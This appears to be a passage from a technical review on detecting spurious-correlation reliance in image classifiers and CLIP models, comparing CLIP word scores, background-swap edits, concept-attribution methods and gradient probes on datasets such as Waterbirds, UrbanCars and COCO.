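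In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (July 2026), Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos tested 194 public models, with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, on three tasks. The first was ordinary ImageNet classification. The second was classifying hair colour in CelebA, where gender is the spurious cue. The third used UrbanCars, a set of composite images that each show a city car or a country car with two possible spurious cues, the background and a second object such as a traffic light or a cow.

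| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average change with a larger model, all else equal (points) | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |

The last row is the most informative because it comes from 26 comparisons in which only the size of the image encoder changed, whereas larger models often differ from smaller ones in other ways too. The UrbanCars results vary widely around their average, with 12 comparisons going up and 13 going down, so size alone does not seem to make a reliable difference there.

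The training data matter more. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about two billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst group in UrbanCars, against 54.1% for those trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. These averages cover different models, so they don't establish Sarridis and colleagues' conclusion that curation alone explains the gap. But curated collections also tended to do better when the researchers compared models of the same type. Wang and colleagues had already found the same on CounterAnimal. Among their ViT-L/14 models, the drop was 16.0 points with LAION-2B and 9.4 with a filtered collection half its size.

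ImageNet accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a scoring model. Three models with 83% to 85% accuracy on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars. UrbanCars accuracy is also an indirect guide, because it measures how well a model classifies cars, while an auditor needs to know, for example, whether the model's similarity score for "boat" rises when an image shows only empty sea.

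A different kind of training could help more than a larger model. Yamada and colleagues found much less concept association bias in OFA, a model trained only to generate text. It chose the right colour for 85.5% of the two-object pictures, compared with 1.1% for CLIP. An auditor could ask a model of this type whether a boat is visible and compare the share of "yes" answers in the two sets of images. Wrong answers would still distort the comparison if they were more common for images with water. Switching models can also replace one bias with another. Fathi and colleagues found that classifiers built from an image generator mixed up colours less often than OpenCLIP but lost far more accuracy when the background changed.

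Targeted training is another option. Kim, Koepke and colleagues trained CLIP further on their altered images and deleted the erased object's name from the caption. The share of correct first choices on COCO rose to 70.1%, compared with 59.8% after further training on the original images alone. On a second dataset, the gain was only 1.2 points.

### Agreement among scoring models

The main keywords stayed much the same when Kim and colleagues replaced CLIP with OpenCLIP, BLIP or BLIP-2. But if all four models associate boats with water, they would all give "boat" a high score for a set of seascapes without boats.

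The evidence suggests that models share such associations. Yamada and colleagues score the colour test from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the model always chooses the other object's colour. CLIP scored 0.96, the part of BLIP trained in the same way as CLIP scored 0.90, and the corresponding part of BLIP-2 scored 0.85. Fathi and colleagues' OpenCLIP model scored 0.88. CounterAnimal provides stronger evidence, because Wang and colleagues picked its backgrounds with a model trained on one web collection, and the drops reappeared in models trained on OpenAI's separate collection. Different collections can teach the same association because it exists in the world, as when people photograph boats on water.

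To check whether the images contain boats, an auditor needs a method that doesn't rely on captions of whole scenes. A person could look through the example's 98 misclassified landbird images in a few minutes. An object detector trained on hand-drawn boxes around boats would scale better, and its errors would have partly different causes from CLIP's.

### When CLIP is also the audited classifier

CLIP can also rely on shortcuts when used as a classifier. Ye and colleagues tested it zero-shot on Waterbirds. A small version (ViT-B/32) reached 80.4% average accuracy but 27.5% on the worst group, and a larger one (ViT-L/14) reached 88.6% and 27.6%. Neither was trained on Waterbirds, so the link between birds and backgrounds came from web captions.

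If the same CLIP model then scores the words, the two measurements are no longer separate. A zero-shot classifier calls a landbird a waterbird when the image embedding is closer to "waterbird" than to "landbird". This margin and the similarity to "ocean" are both computed from one image embedding. If they vary across the landbirds in roughly the shape of a joint normal distribution, the CLIP score of a word $w$ is

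$$s_{\text{CLIP}}(w)\approx\frac{\varphi(z)}{E(1-E)}\,\rho_w\,\sigma_w .$$

Here $E$ is the error rate, $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the normal curve at the point that cuts off a share $E$ of the images, $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the similarity to $w$, and $\rho_w$ is its correlation with the margin. For an error rate of 10%, the fraction is about 1.95, so with a standard deviation of 3.5, a correlation of just 0.3 gives a score of about 2, similar to the ResNet-50's score for "forest".

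A correlation of that size can easily arise when CLIP is also the classifier being tested. "Ocean" and "waterbird" occur in similar captions, so their text embeddings are probably similar, and any image feature that raises one similarity score will tend to raise the other. For example, webbed feet or white feathers might raise both scores in an image with no ocean. A separate classifier such as a ResNet-50 doesn't use CLIP's text embeddings, so a correlation has to come from the images or from associations that both models happened to learn.

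The score can still be informative in this case. If CLIP's embedding of a gull-like landbird resembles that of an ocean scene, "ocean" may describe the classifier's features quite well, even though the photograph shows no ocean. Collecting photographs of landbirds in front of oceans would then address the wrong problem.

The overlap between the scoring model and the audited classifier is easy to miss when only part of the classifier comes from CLIP. Lee and colleagues, for example, trained the last layer of a classifier on a frozen CLIP image encoder and also used CLIP to match users' phrases to images. Using a scoring model from another family would reduce the overlap, though models from different families still share some associations.

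Dreyer and colleagues encountered a similar overlap in a medical test. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin lesions, and their analysis of its components suggested that it used a red tint as a sign that a lesion was not melanoma. When they made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Because they changed the colour directly, this result does not depend on whether CLIP labelled the component correctly.

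## Testing reliance by changing the background

Dreyer and colleagues' test on skin lesions worked because they changed the suspected cue themselves, whereas a CLIP score compares pictures that may also differ in other ways. Testing whether a boat classifier relies on water requires keeping the boat, replacing the water and checking whether the output changes.

### One image, then a whole class

Take a photograph of a gull over the sea. An auditor cuts out the gull, pastes it onto several water scenes and several land scenes, and runs the audited classifier on every copy. With $p(o,b)$ for the probability of "waterbird" when object $o$ is on background $b$, the effect of water on this gull is

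$$\Delta(o)=\frac{1}{|B_1|}\sum_{b\in B_1}p(o,b)-\frac{1}{|B_0|}\sum_{b\in B_0}p(o,b),$$

where $B_1$ contains the water scenes and $B_0$ the land scenes. Both averages come from pasted images, because pasting can lower the probability by itself. Comparing the untouched photograph with a forest copy would mix the two effects.

Changing the background can change the classifier's probability without changing its label. If the probability of "waterbird" for a gull drops from 0.99 to 0.70, the classifier still labels the gull a waterbird. The drop shows that the classifier used the background, which a CLIP score would not detect.

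For a whole class, the auditor averages $\Delta$ over many objects and also counts the labels that change. Suppose 200 waterbirds each appear once on water and once on land, and the model classifies 95% correctly on water and 65% on land, as in the earlier example.

| | Right on land | Wrong on land |
|---|---|---|
| Right on water | 128 | 62 |
| Wrong on water | 2 | 8 |

Accuracy is 30 points higher on water, with a standard error of about 3.4 points. The table also shows that 62 of the 190 answers that were correct on water, or 33%, were wrong without it. The two accuracies alone could only give a range for this share.

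Testing the same birds on both backgrounds helps most when the effect is small. If water changed only 4 of the 200 answers, all in the same direction, the difference would be 2 points with a standard error of 1.0 point. With different birds on each background and accuracies of 90% and 88%, the standard error would be 3.1 points, too large to detect a 2-point difference.

*UNMASK* tests text classifiers, but it is a good example of what to report. It gives the mean change in probability over the pairs, a 95% confidence interval and a standardised effect size. It counts a cue as exploited only if removing the cue lowers the probability of the associated label by more than a set minimum and the drop is statistically significant. An auditor of a bird classifier should report the same figures for landbirds, to check that the forest does not simply make all birds harder to see.

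### What else an edit can change

A pasted bird can have hard edges, and the light on it may not match the new scene. The subtraction removes such effects only if they are equal on both kinds of background. For example, a white gull cut from a bright sky may have a pale outline that stands out against a forest but not against sea foam.

Waterbirds comes with masks of the birds, but most photographs have no masks. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) trains a network to separate foreground from background, using rough labels for a few hundred images. It then fills the holes that the objects leave and combines the objects with new backgrounds. The paper uses the resulting images to train classifiers, but they could also be used to test whether a classifier relies on the background.

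An image generator may also redraw the object. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes this problem with faces, where some editing methods change a person's apparent gender along with the hair colour because the two are correlated. A generator that associates gulls with the sea might make a gull in a forest look more like a pigeon. A change in the classifier's answer could then be due to the bird's altered appearance rather than the new background.

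Replacing a whole scene changes several attributes at once. Swapping a harbour for a forest removes the water, the boats, the dock and the open sky, so it can't show which of them the model relied on. To test "boat", the auditor would have to erase the boats and leave the water.

One can also start with the classifier's answer and have a program search for an edit that changes it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows a program that was supposed to change the answer from "not smiling" to "smiling". It left the mouth alone and made a watermark more opaque, which suggests that the classifier used the watermark. The edit has to be visible to be useful, because a tiny, noise-like change can alter the answer without pointing to any cue.

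### Twenty backgrounds for each object

In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tested how changing the background affects CLIP itself as a classifier. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to put each object in front of 20 backgrounds, including a calm ocean, a snowy landscape and a living room. This gave 33,000 images, the core of a collection called COVAR. CLIP then classified each image into one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

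Accuracy was 23.8 points lower on average than on the original photographs. It fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels (small birds that live by streams).

These drops include any harm from the editing, because the edited images are compared with unedited photographs. In the supplement to *Concept Regions Matter*, 41 people rated how well the edits preserved the objects, giving an average of 4.86 out of 5, but people may overlook small changes in texture that affect a classifier. Comparing two edited images, such as the same shark in an ocean and in a living room, would avoid this problem.

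CLIP's wrong predictions are better evidence of reliance on the background, since every object appears equally often on every background. For images with railway tracks in the background, its most common predictions included "bullet train" and "freight car", neither of which is among the 33 classes. Poor editing could explain why CLIP fails to recognise a slug, but not why it predicts a train, unless the editing model added a train to the image.

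To trace errors to parts of an image, Agarwal and colleagues developed a method called CCI (Cluster-based Concept Importance). CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into small square patches. CCI sorts the patches into seven groups with similar embeddings, which might correspond to water, sky and parts of a car. It then blocks the encoder's attention to one group at a time and measures how far the similarity to a class name falls. If $s$ is the original similarity and $s_k$ the similarity with group $k$ blocked, the importance of the group is

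$$w_k=\frac{s-s_k}{\sum_j (s-s_j)} .$$

This is also an intervention, but it takes place inside the encoder, so nobody has to paint a new background.

The supplement applies CCI to cars in water from NICO, a collection of images of objects in various settings. When CLIP correctly chose "car", the important regions were on the car. When it chose "ship", the important regions were in the water and sky, so much of the similarity to "ship" came from the surroundings. But these were different photographs, and the misclassified car may have been harder to see. Pasting that car onto a road would show whether CLIP could recognise it there.

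Agarwal and colleagues call an error background-driven if the important regions for the wrong answer lie mainly in the background. Such errors made up 15.6% of those that OpenAI's ViT-B/16 made on COVAR's new backgrounds. When they also shrank the objects, so that the background filled more of the picture, the share rose to 33.9% and accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%. On CounterAnimal, the set of animals on usual and unusual backgrounds, the shares were 6.2% and 7.3%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal have other causes, such as confusion between similar species.

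This measure probably understates reliance on the background, because it detects evidence for the wrong answer but not the absence of evidence for the right one. If CLIP recognises swans partly by the water, it may mistake a swan on grass for a goose. The important regions for "goose" would then be on the bird, even though the missing water caused the error.

It is also unclear how thoroughly CCI blocks a region. According to the paper, it blocks attention in every layer of the encoder, but according to the supplement, it does so only in the last layer. Earlier layers mix information between patches, so if CCI blocks attention only in the last layer, the car's patches could still carry information about the water.

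### Adding an object that suggests another class

A background test needs a candidate cue, and CLIP scores can supply one only if the classifier makes errors. Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, instead use a classifier's weights to find candidates. Their method, BEE, trains a linear layer on CLIP embeddings. The weights for each class start as the text embedding of the class name, and training moves them towards whatever helps to predict the class. The candidates are phrases from image captions. A language model first removes any phrases that name a class or an example of one.

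If $w_k$ stands for the trained weights of class $k$ and $t_c$ for the embedding of phrase $c$, the score is

$$s_k(c)=w_k\cdot t_c-\min_{k'}\,w_{k'}\cdot t_c .$$

With two classes, a positive score means the classifier favors class $k$ when it receives the phrase in place of an image. The formula resembles the CLIP score's, but it compares the text embedding with the classifier's weights instead of with a difference between two sets of images.

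On Waterbirds, BEE found "forest", "bamboo" and "grass" for landbirds and "water", "lake" and "boat" for waterbirds, which largely agrees with the keywords of Kim and colleagues. BEE also works where CLIP scores provide little evidence. Păduraru and colleagues removed all birds on unusual backgrounds from the data, then trained a classifier with a penalty for using BEE's phrases. Its worst-group accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 43.2% for ordinary training and 46.6% with a penalty on random phrases.

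To check suspected cues for ImageNet, they used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of an object alone and 1,000 with the cue added, and inspected the pictures by hand.

| Object | Added cue | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy with cue (%) | Suggested wrong class | Predicted with cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl | firemen | 100.0 | 5.3 | fire truck | 93.4 |
| Bernese mountain dog | shrimp and pasta | 99.8 | 10.6 | American lobster | 37.2 |
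| Mexican hairless dog | man reading a newspaper | 47.5 | 0.9 | crossword | 36.6 |

Without the cue, the classifier never predicted the suggested class. The cues also affected other ImageNet classifiers. A ResNet-50 recognised all the peafowl shown alone but only 30.1% of those shown with firemen.

These are new pictures, not edits of the same one, so a peafowl among firemen may be smaller or partly hidden. The rise in "fire truck" predictions is better evidence of reliance on the background than the fall in accuracy, because hiding part of a peafowl would not make it look like a fire truck. The result for shrimp is less clear, because accuracy fell by 89.2 points but the share of "American lobster" predictions rose by only 37.2. More than half of the lost correct predictions went to other classes, perhaps because a plate of pasta is itself a prominent subject.

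### Comparisons that remove nothing

Some tests sound like interventions but compare different photographs. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) measure a model's accuracy on images with an attribute and subtract its accuracy on images without it. They give a boat misclassified because the image has no water as an example of what a large difference might reveal. However, they report no experiment on boats, and their test does not remove the water from any picture.

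Their clearest result is for baby pacifiers. On ImageNet's training images of pacifiers, a CLIP model was 62.1 points more accurate when an object detector found a baby in the picture. Visibility is unlikely to explain the gap, because a baby's mouth hides part of the pacifier, while a pacifier on its own is usually in full view. This makes the comparison stronger than most of its kind, although erasing the baby would test the model's reliance on it directly.

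Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, apply a similar comparison to multimodal language models, which answer questions about images. For each object, GPT-4 proposes up to 32 cues, such as a road for a fire hydrant. A detector then ranks photographs of the object by how clearly they show each cue. SpurLens asks the audited model whether the object is present in the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking, and keeps the cue with the largest gap in accuracy. It does the same with photographs that do not contain the object, to see whether the cue makes the model report it anyway. These are the results on COCO for three of the five models:

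| Model | Object present, with cue (%) | Object present, without cue (%) | Object absent, with cue (%) | Object absent, without cue (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0 | 67.6 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2 | 95.0 | 80.0 | 18.1 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9 | 86.4 | 6.8 | 0.3 |

Each figure is the share of "yes" answers. Choosing the largest gap inflates the differences. With 100 photographs at each end and an accuracy near 90%, the largest gap among 20 irrelevant cues could be about 8 points by chance. Hosseini and colleagues found larger gaps than those of a random baseline, but some of the smaller ones may still be due in large part to selection.

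The last two columns are better evidence of reliance because a "yes" can't depend on how visible the fire hydrant is when the picture doesn't contain one. The photographs still differ in other ways, though, so something other than the road might have misled the model.

Hosseini and colleagues also intervened on the object rather than the background, deleting the parts of the model's input that covered the object and keeping the rest of the picture. Qwen2-VL still reported the object in 35.3% of the COCO photographs with the cue and 15.1% of those without it, compared with 5.5% for a black image. The surroundings evidently contributed to its answers, although the shape of the deleted area may also have revealed the object.

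### A test from inside the classifier

In May 2026, Vitry and colleagues proposed a test that uses the audited classifier's own activations. They cut patches from the images that the classifier assigns to a class and record the activations just before its final layer. Non-negative matrix factorisation then expresses the activations of each patch as a sum of recurring patterns, which they call concepts. On Waterbirds, they used ten concepts per class. One responded to features of the bird and another to the sea.

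For each misclassified image, they calculate how the activations would have to change to correct the error. With $a$ for the activations, $L$ for the loss on the true class and $d$ for the step size, they take one gradient step,

$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L .$$

The classifier's weights stay the same. A concept is active if its share in the sum is above zero, and the test records which concepts become active or inactive. For waterbirds, a spurious concept such as the sea should become active when the step corrects a missed waterbird, and inactive when it corrects a landbird misclassified as a waterbird.

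Let $f_M$ be the share of missed waterbirds in which the concept is active before the step and $f_M'$ the share after it. Let $f_F$ and $f_F'$ be the same shares for the landbirds mistaken for waterbirds. The score of the concept is

$$S=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(f_M'-f_M)+(f_F-f_F')\right].$$

If the sea is active in 10% of the missed waterbirds before the step and 80% after it, the first difference is 0.7. If it falls from 90% to 30% in the mistaken landbirds, the second difference is 0.6, and the score is 0.65.

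Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as spurious if it scores above 0.55. On Waterbirds, the patches that activated such concepts most strongly were on average more than 80% background. But they used the bird masks to help choose the threshold, and an auditor would not usually have those masks. In a simpler experiment with coloured digits, they report that no concept in an unbiased classifier scored above 0.7, so the 0.55 threshold could wrongly flag concepts that score between 0.55 and 0.7.

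Some algebra shows what the gradient step does. The last stage of their bird classifier is linear, so with two classes and before any negative values are set to zero,

$$a'=a+d\,(1-p_y)(w_y-w_{\text{other}}),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class and the two $w$ are the weights of the classes. Every missed waterbird moves in the same direction, towards whatever the classifier treats as evidence for waterbirds. That includes the bill as well as the sea. The sea gets a higher score only because most missed waterbirds already show a bill, so the bill concept cannot newly appear. If leaves hid the bills and caused the errors, the bill could pass the threshold too. CLIP scores have a similar weakness when the errors come from the object.

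Removing the flagged concepts is a stronger test. Vitry and colleagues subtracted them from the activations of each test image, without retraining the classifier. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 45.9% to 63.8%. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%, so the gain probably depended on which concepts were removed. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 53.8%, but the result for random concepts (45.4%, with a standard error of 17.9) is too uncertain for a useful comparison.

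This intervention shows that the classifier's predictions depended on certain activations, but not what those activations represent. To name the concepts, Vitry and colleagues looked at the patches and ran a labelling model built on CLIP. Its labels for the waterbird concepts included "wave" and "sea" but also "blue whale", which more likely came from CLIP's association of whales with the sea than from anything in the pictures.

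*Caption-Driven Explainability* (Koller, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove CLIP's own associations from such a test. It replaces some of the activations in CLIP's image encoder with similar ones from the audited classifier, then measures how the similarities to several captions change. Measuring the change should cancel CLIP's original contribution. The method correctly found that a classifier of red fives and green eights used colour, but coloured digits are much simpler than birds in front of lakes.

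### Cost, errors and proof

The tests differ in what they change, and this limits what they can prove.

| Test | What it changes | Needs errors | Main cost | What a clear result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | nothing | yes | captions, then seconds | a word is associated with errors |
| Accuracy with and without an attribute | nothing | yes | detecting the attribute | the attribute is associated with accuracy |
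| Background swap | the background | no | editing and checking images | the classifier relies on the scene |
| New images with an added object | the cue and the rest of the picture | no | generating and checking images | reliance, if the suggested class becomes more common |
| CCI | attention to a region | no | several runs per image | the region supports the answer |
| Gradient probe with suppression | internal activations | yes | one gradient per error | reliance on a feature whose name is uncertain |

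Testing 20 words on 200 objects each, with and without the attribute, would take 8,000 edited images, whereas computing CLIP scores for the same words takes almost no time. An auditor should therefore use the scores to decide which edits to make first, but also test a few low-scoring words, because otherwise they cannot tell what the scores missed.

No study seems to have compared CLIP scores with interventions over many attributes, so nobody knows how often a high score corresponds to reliance. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) provides a suitable test bed of 130 artificial models with 18 known kinds of reliance, such as a bird detector whose output falls if there is no beach. The paper uses these models to evaluate a language-model agent that generates and edits images to find the cue, but does not include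 CLIP scores in the comparison. Adding them would be easy, but the result might be too favourable because most of the models use SigLIP to decide whether the attribute is present, and SigLIP may share CLIP's associations.

The closest evidence on how often plausible cues pass an intervention test comes from *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with 11,225 image questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of the errors to spurious cues, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these. For each of the 194, the researchers generated ten images with the cue and ten without it. They kept the cue if at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate on the images with it, and 124 passed.

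So more than a third of the cues that both a model and a person had selected as convincing failed the test. Some of the 124 may have passed by luck. With only ten images of each kind and an accuracy around 50%, a cue with no effect would pass for at least one of three independent models about a third of the time. These candidates came from individual errors, whereas CLIP scores average over many images, so the failure rate for high-scoring words could be quite different. Waterbirds would be a good dataset for measuring that rate, because its masks let anyone put the same bird on any background.
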